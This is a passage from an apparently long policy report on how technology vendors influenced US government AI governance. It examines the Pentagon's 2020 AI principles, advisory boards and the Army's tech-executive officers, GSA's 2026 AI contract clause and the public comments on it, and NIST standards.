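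| Traceable | Technical experts should understand the systems, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation | "Relevant personnel" will understand the systems, with the same auditable materials |
| Reliable | Tests should cover safety, security and robustness within a well-defined domain of use | Tests will cover safety, security and effectiveness within well-defined uses |
| Governable | Systems should avoid unintended harm and allow "human or automated" shutdown if they escalate or otherwise misbehave | Systems will avoid unintended consequences, and it will be possible to shut them down if they misbehave |

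Some of the edits made the text firmer by changing "should" to "will" throughout. Others weakened it. The text no longer explicitly makes anyone responsible for "outcomes", and it requires the Pentagon to minimise unintended bias instead of avoiding it, though "minimise" may be more honest, because no one can promise a system without any. The loss of "robustness" is harder to explain, because an image classifier can be effective in a trial and still fail when the weather changes or an enemy tries to deceive it.

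The change from "human beings" to "DoD personnel" could matter most to vendors. The board's phrase was broad enough to include a vendor's engineers, whereas the adopted one makes the Pentagon's own staff responsible for development. The change may simply reflect that a department writes rules for the people it commands. Pentagon officials made these edits after the board had finished its work, so the edits cannot be attributed to vendors without evidence that companies asked for them.

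The board's influence on the principles as a whole is well documented. Dana Deasy, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, publicly thanked it for recommendations "that led to the adoption" of the principles. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture without also seeing a shift away from the public interest. Such a shift is difficult to find here because the Pentagon had no general set of AI principles before the board wrote one.

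### Did any principle cost the vendors something?

On paper, some of the principles demand quite a lot of vendors, which one would not expect if executives had shaped them to favour their own companies.

Traceability would probably be the hardest principle for a developer of commercial models to meet, because it calls for "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation", and developers often treat the details of their training data as a trade secret. The reliability principle is also awkward for them. The Pentagon is supposed to define a system's uses and test it for those, but a general-purpose chatbot sells well because customers can use it for almost anything.

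A requirement that users be able to switch a system off can be easy for a vendor to meet. An agency can disconnect a chatbot by no longer sending it questions. The requirement is harder to meet for AI inside a drone or a vehicle, which must remain safe after the AI stops, and harder still if the vendor has to build something that detects unintended behaviour. A customer that can switch off a product may also find it easier to change suppliers, if it has another way to do the job.

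Like an OMB memorandum, however, the principles bind a vendor only where a contract repeats them. The board's 12 recommendations for putting the principles into practice include reliability benchmarks, better testing and a classification of uses by risk, with more caution for the riskier ones. The board also recommended more research funding in several areas, and incentives for "the rapid adoption of mature technologies in low-risk applications". It did not recommend a standard contract clause, a duty on vendors to disclose information or an outside audit.

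The board also did not rule out any use of AI. It wrote that the principles were meant "neither to gloss over contentious issues nor restrict the Department's capabilities". Google's own AI principles of June 2018 ruled out AI for weapons at the time, but the board, whose members included Schmidt and Medin, did not propose the same limit for the government. This may have suited companies that hoped for defence work. However, the Pentagon had asked for principles consistent with its mission and was very unlikely to adopt a ban on AI weapons, so a board made up entirely of professors might have written the same thing.

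Critics complained from the start that the principles were vague. The main example in The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) was the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which can be interpreted in many ways. But the Pentagon had already required "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, years before the board existed. The best-known vague phrase in the principles therefore came from the military, with "care" added in 2020.

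The executives' work in 2019 did not give them lasting control over the doctrine. By early 2026 the principles had lost much of their standing. According to Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026), the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy did not mention them and instead ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms, which let the government use AI for every lawful purpose, into AI contracts within 180 days. The Pentagon also redefined "responsible AI" that year. A former senior defence official told Defense One that testing standards mattered more than the policies around them.

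### The National Security Commission on AI

Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in a 2018 defence law. Its 15 members included Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Andrew Moore of Google Cloud. In the commission's first year, Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft were fighting over a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion.

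The commission at first kept its meetings and records closed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued it in 2019. That December, federal judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission was an agency subject to the Freedom of Information Act. In June 2020 he ruled that it was also an advisory committee and had to open its meetings to the public. By then the commissioners had already chosen their subjects in closed meetings and sent Congress an interim report and their first set of detailed recommendations.

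Congress took up several of the commission's proposals in the defence act for fiscal year 2021. For example, it moved the Pentagon's Joint AI Center under the Deputy Secretary of Defense and authorised a senior steering committee on emerging technology. These measures may have helped vendors by speeding up adoption, but they concern organisation and do little to define what makes an AI system acceptable. The same is true of the commission's best-known funding request, made in its final report of March 2021, to raise federal spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026.

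The commission's less famous *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* had a more direct effect on responsible-use criteria. It recommended practices such as documenting data and design choices, testing systems against deliberate attacks and monitoring them after deployment. Horvitz, who was Microsoft's chief scientific officer, is the first-named author of a version published in 2021. The Advancing American AI Act, passed in 2022 and one of the two statutes behind OMB's AI memoranda, directed OMB to consider these practices when writing its guidance for agencies.

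This is the clearest path from a serving vendor executive to a civilian rule, but it is a weak one because an official can consider a practice and then reject it. The practices would also give every developer more work, so they do not appear to favour Microsoft in particular. A large company could, however, handle the extra work more easily than a small one, which is the kind of advantage Stigler's theory suggests looking for.

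In October 2022, after the commission had closed, Eamon Javers of CNBC reported that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while chairing it, and that venture funds he had helped to finance had made dozens more such investments. Javers found no indication that Schmidt had broken any ethics rule. But even if ethics officials knew about all of these stakes, the public could not take them into account when reading the commission's advice. The investments don't show that any recommendation was wrong, since someone who thinks AI is important may both invest in it and sincerely urge the government to do the same.

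### The advisers of 2026

The Pentagon announced the end of the Defense Innovation Board on 29 January 2026. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) presented the board's merger with the Defense Science Board as a way to end overlapping advice and delay.

The new board has fewer prominent technology executives. The Department of War lists 33 members after a second round of appointments, none of whom leads a large AI developer. Eight are listed with a retired military rank, and others are former officials, scientists or investors, including Shaun Maguire of the venture capital firm Sequoia. A former senior defence official complained to Defense One that the initial members were all white and mostly male, and thought this would reduce the board's credibility with the public.

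The new board's first tasks concern a missile test site on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and software delivery across the Pentagon, and have little to do with responsible AI. Defense One had wondered whether the board would meet in public, as the Defense Innovation Board did. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) closed at least one meeting, a three-day session in July, including the final vote, because the whole discussion would involve classified material. That is a reasonable ground for a study of a missile range. Members of the public could still send the board written statements, but they would not hear its members discuss them.

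Executives from the large vendors now have a more prominent place on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) names 13 members, including Sergey Brin of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle. Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* counts 12 of the 13 as leading technology executives; the other is a university researcher. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, also found university scientists nearly absent.

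David Sacks, a venture capitalist, co-chairs the council with the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios. Sacks had earlier received ethics waivers to work on AI policy at the White House as a special government employee. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he had sold some technology holdings, including shares in Amazon and Meta, but that he and the investment firm Craft Ventures still had more than 400 investments in AI-related technology companies. Washington University's Kathleen Clark, who specialises in government ethics, called the documents "sham ethics waivers", saying they lacked rigorous and objective analysis. Michigan Public also describes such waivers as routine for special government employees, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's assurance that its own waivers are rare.

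The Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* describes the council's membership as a way for companies to steer policy. That may be right, but the evidence so far concerns who sits on the council and what they own, and nobody has traced a responsible-use criterion to the council's advice. A seat gives an executive access to the President and a chance to shape the agenda, which is different from changing a contract term or a test.

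### Executives in uniform

The U.S. Army has gone further by making some executives officers. Its *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) announced a reserve unit of part-time senior advisers from technology companies. The first four members joined as lieutenant colonels in June 2025: Shyam Sankar of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth of Meta; Kevin Weil, then at OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Three more joined in June 2026, according to the Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps*. One came from the internet company Cloudflare, one from the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and one had previously worked at Facebook and Reddit.

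The unit is a military formation, not an advisory committee, so the rules on balanced membership and open meetings do not seem to apply. Conflict-of-interest rules do apply, but the Army's account of them has been confusing. Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that the first four executives commissioned would not recuse themselves from their companies' dealings with the Pentagon, and found "virtually no systemic oversight" of the possible conflict. An Army spokesperson said at the time that the officers would not make purchasing decisions.

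A year later the Army described a stricter system. In *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit* (Baker, 2026), a spokesperson said that members must withdraw from any matter affecting their financial interests. They must also file confidential financial disclosures and take ethics training every year, and lawyers review each assignment. The Army may have tightened its rules after the criticism. Both accounts may also be accurate, if members withdraw from Army work that affects their companies but keep their company jobs, including those that involve selling to the Pentagon. Because the disclosures are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether any member has ever withdrawn from a matter.

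OpenAI announced a $200 million defence contract within days of the first swearing-in. The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* puts one of Palantir's Army contracts at $823 million and Sankar's reported stock and options at more than $200 million. It also reports that a watchdog group, the Democracy Defenders Fund, has asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether the appointments break conflict-of-interest law. No evidence has emerged that a member helped win any of these contracts. Deals this large take months to arrange, so the timing of OpenAI's announcement proves very little.

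Members must serve at least 112 hours a year. The Army told Baker that members had advised on ammunition supply chains, industrial investment, autonomous systems and defence against drones, and that they advise Army teams directly on technical changes to systems. Advice on strategies for autonomous systems could well affect what the Army regards as responsible use. But the Army has not published that advice, and there is no draft to compare with a final text, as there was for the 2019 principles.

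### Free expertise and missing recommendations

Defenders of these arrangements point out that the government gets advice from people it could not easily hire. Sankar would earn roughly $10,000 a year as a part-time officer and has promised to give the money to an Army charity. Military.com spoke to nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides and found strong support for bringing technologists into uniform, although nearly all the interviewees criticised how the Army had done it. Katherine Kuzminski of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said a war in the Indo-Pacific would require more such technologists.

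The defenders can also say that officials remain free to reject the boards' advice. The Pentagon showed this when it rewrote all five principles and later left them out of its strategy.

That reply works better against bad recommendations than against missing ones. Critics worry about agenda-setting because officials cannot consider a proposal that never reaches them. If the Defense Innovation Board had recommended that every AI contract include a duty to disclose training data, the Pentagon would have had to decide whether to adopt it. The missing recommendation is not evidence of bad faith, because the Pentagon had asked for ethical principles, not contract terms. The board published the comments it received, so a researcher could look for requests to impose duties on vendors and see how the board handled them.

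Undisclosed investments make the problem worse because readers don't know to look for a second opinion when a committee whose chairman invests in AI companies recommends more spending on AI. Ethics officials may know about the investments and still have no legal reason to object, since the recommendation concerns the whole industry.

The 2020 principles get a mixed result on the four questions for telling capture from useful advice. The companies had a stake, because the Pentagon might one day judge their products by the principles, but that stake was remote while no contract contained the principles. The text kept the purpose the Pentagon had set and did not obviously shut out rivals. Informed people without a commercial interest took part in the consultation, but they did not necessarily agree with the result. The arms control activists in particular may have wanted much more.

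The principles are weakest on outside checks of vendors' compliance. The board gave the job of assessing implementation to the Joint AI Center, a Pentagon office independent of the vendors. But the center was also supposed to speed up the use of AI, which gave it its own reasons to want the vendors' products in service. It could check a commercial model's data sources only if the developer agreed to show them, and neither the board nor the Pentagon had written a rule requiring this.

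## Do public comments change the rules, and whose comments count?

Advisory boards seldom record who proposed or removed a sentence. The influence of public comments is easier to trace because an agency publishes a draft, outsiders request changes in writing, and anyone can compare those requests with the next version. For example, GSA published two drafts of its AI contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, in 2026 and took comments on both before issuing the text now in force. Vendors won many of the changes they wanted but lost several arguments, and one important addition probably came from a law professor.

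### Two drafts and a deviation

GSA posted the first draft on 6 March 2026 with a routine update to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts through which agencies buy commercial products. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) noted that this was not traditional notice-and-comment rulemaking and left very little time to respond. After industry complained, GSA extended the deadline from 20 March to 3 April. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) went to a GSA email address rather than a public docket like the one GSA opened in June, so the first round of comments will be harder for outsiders to reconstruct.

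The second draft appeared in the Federal Register on 17 June. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) invited comments until 3 August, and the agency held a listening session at George Washington University's law school in July. GSA also asked the public five questions, which Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists. They covered the clause's scope, the clarity of its rules on data and accountability, the roles of companies in the supply chain, how to pass duties down to those companies, and foreign control of models. None covered the bias language or the government's right to test models, though commenters raised both.

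GSA issued the final text in late September as a class deviation, in memo RGO-2026-01. Contracting officers could use the clause at once, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. A formal rulemaking with another comment period is supposed to follow, so the wording could change again. According to Will, GSA does not expect to publish a line-by-line account of the changes, which would have been the best evidence of which comments mattered.

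The second round drew more than 75 comments, including one each from Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, also commented, as did PSC (2026), the Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, and ACT (2026), a trade association for app developers. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the contractors' coalition, by then using the longer name Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, set passages of the June draft beside the changes it wanted. Microsoft was represented in at least two comments, its own and the Business Software Alliance's, so the number of comments would be a poor guide to how many separate interests took part.

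The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), all civil liberties and digital rights groups, sent a joint letter. Jessica Tillipman, who directs procurement law studies at George Washington University, spoke at the listening session. She later set out the argument in full in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* (Tillipman, 2026).

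### Eight provisions compared

The October wording in the table comes from Will and from a client alert by the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

| Provision | March draft | June draft | October deviation | Who asked for a change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government's licence | "Any lawful Government purpose"; no refusals based on vendors' discretionary policies | Only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order; no-refusal rule gone | No reported change from June | Contractors, in the first round | Vendors won by June |
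| "Unbiased AI principles" | "Commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | "Ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" towards factual answers; most references to the principles gone | Business Software Alliance; EFF, CDT and two other groups | Both sides won most of what they wanted |
| Duties passed to model developers | Prime contractor answers for every "Service Provider" | Separate flowdown clauses for four roles, including developer | Flowdown only to subcontractors that handle government data | Nvidia, PSC, ACT | Largely met |
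| Open-weight models | Ban on all foreign AI components | "Maximize" use of US-controlled models; incidental foreign components allowed | Exception from foreign-control flowdown for fully open models, but not for open-weight ones | Nvidia, Microsoft, Business Software Alliance | Partly met |
| Contractors' internal use | Covered | Covered if government data passes through the model, with exceptions | Excluded unless the government receives or accesses the tool, or the contracting officer says otherwise | Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement | Largely met |
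| Decommissioning costs | Contractor pays reasonable costs, with no cap | Contracting officer sets a cap as a percentage of contract value | Cap of 25% of the affected order | Unclear who proposed 25% | Vendors gained a fixed limit |
| Government testing | Own benchmarks at any time, with no duty to disclose them | Same, but disclosure if bias is the ground for adverse action | Right to test kept; government may suspend use "at any time" | Business Software Alliance, ACT | Vendors failed to remove the right |
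| "Government usage context" | Undefined | Undefined | Defined | Tillipman | Close to the proposed test |

### The licence and the vendor's own terms

GSA's largest concession came after the first round of comments and concerned the licence it had proposed in March. The proposed licence was irrevocable for the length of the contract and allowed use of the AI "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the proposal, the system could not refuse a request because of the vendor's own discretionary policies, although the vendor would not have to retrain the model or alter its weights. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) linked the proposal to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI developer Anthropic, which had objected to a similar condition.

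The June draft contained neither provision. It limited the licence to the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and to the commercially available features needed to fulfil it. Pullin and colleagues list the unlimited licence among industry's criticisms and conclude that GSA had visibly addressed the most significant concerns from the first round. The narrower licence probably survived in the October clause. Will compares that clause with the June draft and reports no change to the licence, but does not quote it.

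In October GSA kept a provision that makes the clause override any conflicting contractor policy, terms of service or click-through agreement. For instance, if a vendor's terms of service banned automated testing, they could not prevent a test that the clause allows. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement had wanted the override to cover only the security, integrity and confidentiality of government data.

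### Duties that follow the data

Some of the companies behind an AI product have no contract with the agency that uses it. The March draft made the prime contractor responsible for any outside company that provided, operated or licensed the AI. The June draft sorted these companies into four roles: developer, operator, integrator and service provider. Each role had its own duties, which the prime contractor had to pass down to the companies.

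This arrangement fit poorly with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers may have no dealings with the prime contractor and may not know that a federal agency uses their work. PSC called the flowdown to these developers unworkable. Nvidia, which sells chips and also publishes open models, warned that the rule would exclude such models from government contracts. Will quotes the alternative that Nvidia's Bruce Andrews proposed: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

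GSA largely took this approach in October. It dropped the four roles and defined a subcontractor as a company that supplies something in connection with the contract and also handles government data. If an integrator runs an open-weight model on its own servers for an agency, the duties apply to the integrator but not to the model's developer, which doesn't receive the agency's prompts. If the integrator instead sends the prompts to the developer's servers, the developer handles government data, so the duties apply to it as well.

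This makes sense for protecting data, because a company cannot leak prompts it never receives. It works less well for accuracy and safety, which depend heavily on how the developer trained the model. The contractor's duty of "reasonable efforts" extends to designing and training the model, but an integrator that uses someone else's open-weight model did neither. The integrator can test the model, change its instructions or pick a different one, but it may have no contract with the developer and no way to demand information.

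As Will reported in August, Palantir had called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of how another company's AI behaves. GSA still kept the prime contractor responsible for carrying out the clause. It also changed the standard for vetting AI subcontractors from "due diligence" to "best efforts", which sounds stricter, though much will depend on how contracting officers interpret it.

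The prime contractor can show compliance through flowdown terms, statements from subcontractors and records of its own checks. This partly meets a request from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which wanted contractors not to be liable when a model's developer refuses to cooperate.

Vendors wanted different things here. Relief for companies that publish models leaves more of the burden on companies that build products with them. Nvidia and Palantir, for example, gave officials rather different views of where the duties should fall.

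### Open models, office tools and the cap on costs

The June draft replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to "maximize" the use of models that US companies develop, manage and operate. It allowed incidental foreign components if they posed no security or foreign-control risk. The Business Software Alliance argued that contractors often can't tell where a model came from. Developers fine-tune existing models, or distil them into smaller ones, and the documentation may not mention the original. The group wanted GSA to allow open models of any origin if they met existing security and data-protection rules.

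GSA met this request only in part. Contractors do not have to pass the foreign-control terms down for open-source components or "fully open" models, whose code, weights and training data are all public. The exception does not cover models whose weights alone are public.

There is a reasonable argument for the distinction, since outsiders can check a fully open model's training data for signs of tampering, but they can learn much less from the weights about how the developer produced them. Few developers publish all their training data, though, so the exception probably covers only a small share of the models Nvidia was defending. Nvidia had also cited a July letter supporting open-weight models, which it signed along with more than 230 companies, including Palantir, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI.

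Contractors got more of what they wanted on their internal use of AI. Pullin and colleagues warned that the June draft might apply to a company that used a chatbot to prepare a report for an agency, even if the contract had nothing to do with AI. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked GSA to exclude tools that contractors' staff use for drafting, summarising, research and coding. The October clause generally excludes tools that stay inside the contractor's systems.

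This spares contractors a lot of paperwork, but an agency's data is just as sensitive in a consultant's chatbot as in one the agency has bought. Any limits on what the consultant may do with that data must now come from other parts of the contract, unless the contracting officer decides to apply the clause.

GSA also did the opposite of what both trade groups asked on office software. The June draft exempted models embedded in common commercial products such as word processors, and the groups wanted a broader exemption for commercial software. The October version instead expressly covers document and productivity tools in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data.

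Contractors' financial risk also became more predictable. Under the March draft, a contractor that lost its contract for breaching the bias principles had to pay the reasonable costs of decommissioning the AI. The June draft required the government to first give the contractor written notice and a chance to fix the problem. It also required the contracting officer to cap the decommissioning costs the contractor would owe, and in October GSA set the cap at 25% of the affected order. A known maximum helps a small company decide whether it can afford to bid, but the agency must pay any costs above the cap.

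### A professor's definition

The most technical of the eight provisions may most affect what vendors can learn from their government customers. Both drafts counted logs and metadata as government data. They exempted technical records such as processing times, but only if the records contained no "government usage context", a phrase neither draft defined.

This mattered, Tillipman explained, because a vendor can keep its promise not to train models on an agency's prompts and still learn a lot from how the agency uses its product. A sudden rise in activity, or a feature that staff keep abandoning, may reveal the agency's priorities or what it is likely to buy next. Under the June draft, the contractor would be the first to decide whether such records were government data. It would do this inside its own systems and would not have to record the decision. By the time an official asked about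 the records, the contractor might have reused or deleted them.

Tillipman proposed three questions to settle whether the protections apply:

1. Did the government's use of the system under the contract produce the information in its present form?
2. Does it show something about the government's own work, beyond the system's performance?
3. If no single record shows this, do the records together reasonably support a material inference about the government's nonpublic work?

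GSA's October definition closely follows Tillipman's questions. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it covers a record, or several records taken together, that exists because the government used the model under the contract. The record must also reveal how the government works or reasonably support "a material inference" about its nonpublic "activities, workloads, priorities, or methods". Tillipman's third question uses the same words in the same order.

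The Business Software Alliance, the vendors' trade group, had asked GSA to exclude de-identified or aggregated metadata that didn't identify the government, and to let vendors use data on government use, including inputs and outputs, to develop and improve their products. But the October definition can still cover records that look harmless individually when they are combined. GSA did give hosting, support, security and maintenance companies more access to government data, but only as needed to perform the contract.

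Tillipman did not get everything either. In the article, Tillipman also asked GSA to specify what proof a contractor must offer when the government challenges its classification of a record, and to set a rule for when a general lesson from serving federal users stops being government data. For example, a vendor might learn from an agency that people abandon long forms, confirm this with other customers, and then shorten the forms in its commercial product. Neither rule appears in Will's description of the October clause.

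### Two camps against the bias language

Vendors and civil liberties groups both opposed the "unbiased AI principles", which GSA had taken from the July 2025 presidential order. The Business Software Alliance considered them infeasible as drafted. It asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts and to recognise that developers and government customers share responsibility for what a model produces. The civil liberties groups worried more about political pressure. EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, told Will for *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) that officials might declare some content "ideological" and refuse to work with the company behind it.

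GSA made this part of the clause stricter in June, after the first round of comments, and softened it only after the second. Tillipman, who had also criticised the principles, greeted their removal from most of the clause with "Hallelujah" and thought the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was. GSA had limited room to do more while the order remained in force.

Some of the old language remains. Contractors must supply, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer lists those principles. The government may also test for "unsolicited ideological content". McSherry supported testing for bias but objected to this phrase because people will disagree about what is ideological. CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries told Will that even the new wording on accuracy and objectivity could give an official a little room to pressure a vendor,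 but considered it better balanced than the first draft.

Informed people with nothing to sell also wanted the old wording gone, which makes it harder to call the softer wording regulatory capture. However, they did not necessarily want the vendors' replacement. The principles combined a demand for factual accuracy with a ban on ideological slant, and the civil liberties groups' reported objections were mostly about political misuse. GSA relaxed both requirements. A clause that dropped the ideological language but kept a firm duty to test for and report factual errors might have satisfied those groups just as well, while pleasing the vendors less.

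### What GSA refused

Palantir went furthest, asking GSA to withdraw the rule completely. It argued that the agency had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule and that the clause conflicted with commercial practice. GSA instead went ahead with a deviation from its own acquisition regulation. Palantir can make its case again in the formal rulemaking.

Trade groups also failed to remove the government's right to run its own tests. The Business Software Alliance wanted GSA to use widely available evaluation methods instead of undisclosed government ones. ACT suggested a compromise in which the government would give a general description of its benchmarks at signing and not change it later, so that a contractor would know what the tests measure without seeing the questions. Will's account of the October clause mentions no such disclosure. The government's power to suspend a model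 even grew, since the June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor resolved the model's performance problems.

Another safeguard has changed little across all three versions. Contractors must tell the government within seven days about changes that materially increase output bias, weaken safety guardrails or make the model less truthful. Such a notice may be the only way an agency learns that a model has changed since the agency tested it. The Business Software Alliance had asked GSA to revise the notification rules.

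PSC also asked for a phased timetable, but GSA let contracting officers use the clause immediately and made it mandatory about three weeks later.

### How much credit the comments deserve

GSA's explanation of the changes is too general to show who caused them. A spokesperson told Will that the agency was using stakeholders' feedback to reduce duplicated compliance work, clarify definitions and obligations, and "improve commercial workability". The statement confirms that comments mattered but does not link any of them to a particular sentence in the clause.

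Comparing the texts can help show whether a comment changed a rule, but a match between a request and the final wording may mislead. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement complained that the June draft protected only contractors' "pre-existing" proprietary material, and asked GSA to include material that contractors develop independently after the contract begins. The October definition includes such material. However, GSA's March draft had already excluded intellectual property "developed independently" from the custom work that the government would own. The coalition may have persuaded GSA, or GSA's lawyers may have been making the two definitions consistent.

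The match with Tillipman's test is much stronger evidence. GSA had twice left the term undefined, Tillipman's proposal came before GSA's definition, and the two share distinctive wording. Still, officials may have developed some of the idea themselves or discussed it with others at the listening session.

The texts show little about whose comments counted toward the changes that nearly every commenter wanted. If any one of Microsoft, CDT and Tillipman had said nothing about the bias principles, the result might have been the same. GSA also faced pressure beyond the comments. Will reported that companies were warning they might have to pursue government business outside GSA. An ordinary regulator usually keeps its authority over a company that dislikes a rule, but GSA is trying to get companies to sell to it, and it can't easily tell which of them would really leave.

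The missing evidence would be internal drafts and staff notes that record why the wording changed. A formal rulemaking that explained GSA's choices would also help, even if the explanation came after the decision.

### Evidence from other rules

Research on other agencies gives some reason to expect business comments to carry extra weight. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They compared what commenters asked for with how each rule changed between proposal and final version. Agencies appeared to change rules to suit business commenters, but not other kinds of interest groups.

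GSA's clause fits this pattern only partly. Most of the changes lightened contractors' duties, so a study that measured only their overall direction would record a win for business. It would miss the new definition of usage context, which gives the government protection that the main software trade group had tried to narrow. It would also have trouble classifying the bias language, because civil liberties groups and businesses both wanted the government to require less.

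Comparing what commenters requested with how the text changed also misses some successful comments. A comment may persuade an agency to keep a sentence that others want removed, or affect how officials later interpret the text.

Businesses may have an advantage partly because they can pay lawyers to draft replacement wording, which helps officials writing a contract clause more than a general objection does. The contractors' coalition and the Business Software Alliance both offered specific edits, and Tillipman offered a test that GSA could easily turn into a definition. All three understood procurement law well enough to write in the form the agency needed. A group that represents people affected by government AI may know far more about how it harms them but still be unable to draft a usable clause.

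## Who writes the technical standards that government contracts rely on?

Anyone can send GSA a comment on a draft clause, but influencing a technical standard is much harder because the committees that write standards often work for years in closed meetings, and some charge people to take part. Yet a contract can adopt a whole standard in one line. If a clause requires a vendor to document its AI according to a named framework, its authors' choices become contract terms.

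### How a voluntary standard comes to bind a vendor

US policy favours standards written outside government. Congress put this preference into law in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, and OMB's Circular A-119 explains how agencies should apply it. The January 2016 version requires agencies to use "voluntary consensus standards" in procurement and regulation instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or "otherwise impractical" (OMB, 2016). The policy is meant to save the government money and let it use private expertise.

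To qualify, a standards body must be open to interested parties, follow due process, hear appeals and work by consensus, which OMB defines as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. It should also be balanced, with "no single interest dominating the decision-making". This wording leaves open whether competing AI vendors count as a single interest.

The exception for impractical standards is broad. An agency can reject a standard that would not meet its needs or would be less useful than another. But if it writes its own, it must send OMB a report explaining why. A busy procurement office therefore has some reason to accept whatever the committee produced.

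The circular also distinguishes between empirical and less objective content, which AI standards tend to mix. When an agency considers a standard for use in regulation, OMB expects "primarily empirical" test methods and units to need less scrutiny than standards involving less objective factors. The circular's definition of a standard excludes "institutional codes of ethics."

A voluntary framework can gain legal force when a contract cites it, and GSA's first draft AI clause cited NIST's risk framework. Courts and regulators may also treat a framework as a measure of reasonable care. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that a voluntary NIST profile on AI and cybersecurity could become a "de facto benchmark" for agencies and plaintiffs.

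Some states give companies a legal defence if they follow a named framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives this defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, offered a similar defence and named both NIST's framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

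### How NIST wrote its framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released on 26 January 2023, is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Congress ordered it in a 2020 law. It describes the characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as reliability, security and fairness, and groups the work of managing risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

According to the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), NIST sought input on the framework through a formal request for information, three workshops, public comments on a concept paper and two drafts, and many small group meetings. The first full draft, in March 2022, sorted the qualities of trustworthy AI into technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics and guiding principles, with fairness among the principles. The final version replaced these groups with a single list of seven characteristics,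 including "fair with harmful bias managed".

It is much harder to say which changes the vendors obtained. NIST credits the consultation as a whole and does not link edits to particular commenters. It has published the comments on its drafts, so anyone could compare them with the text, but that comparison would not cover what was said in the small group meetings.

Vendors also had less reason to contest this text than a contract clause, because the framework does not set an acceptable level of risk. Organisations that follow it are expected to measure bias, for example, but they decide how much is too much. If a contract cites the framework, the vendor makes that decision unless the agency sets its own limit.

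The White House has made the most explicit demand for changes since 2023. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST says a revised version is in progress. Such edits automatically apply to any law or contract that refers to the latest version of a NIST document. The Texas defence refers to the latest version of the generative AI profile, so it would change without a vote in Texas if NIST revised the profile in the same way.

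NIST has continued to add to the framework. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile that will advise critical infrastructure operators on which AI risk practices to consider.

### Standards for AI agents

NIST has given industry more of the lead in its work on AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks on their own for hours. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also tests models for the government, launched a programme on agents in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three lines of work: helping industry lead the development of agent standards and the US lead in international standards bodies, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agents' security and identity.

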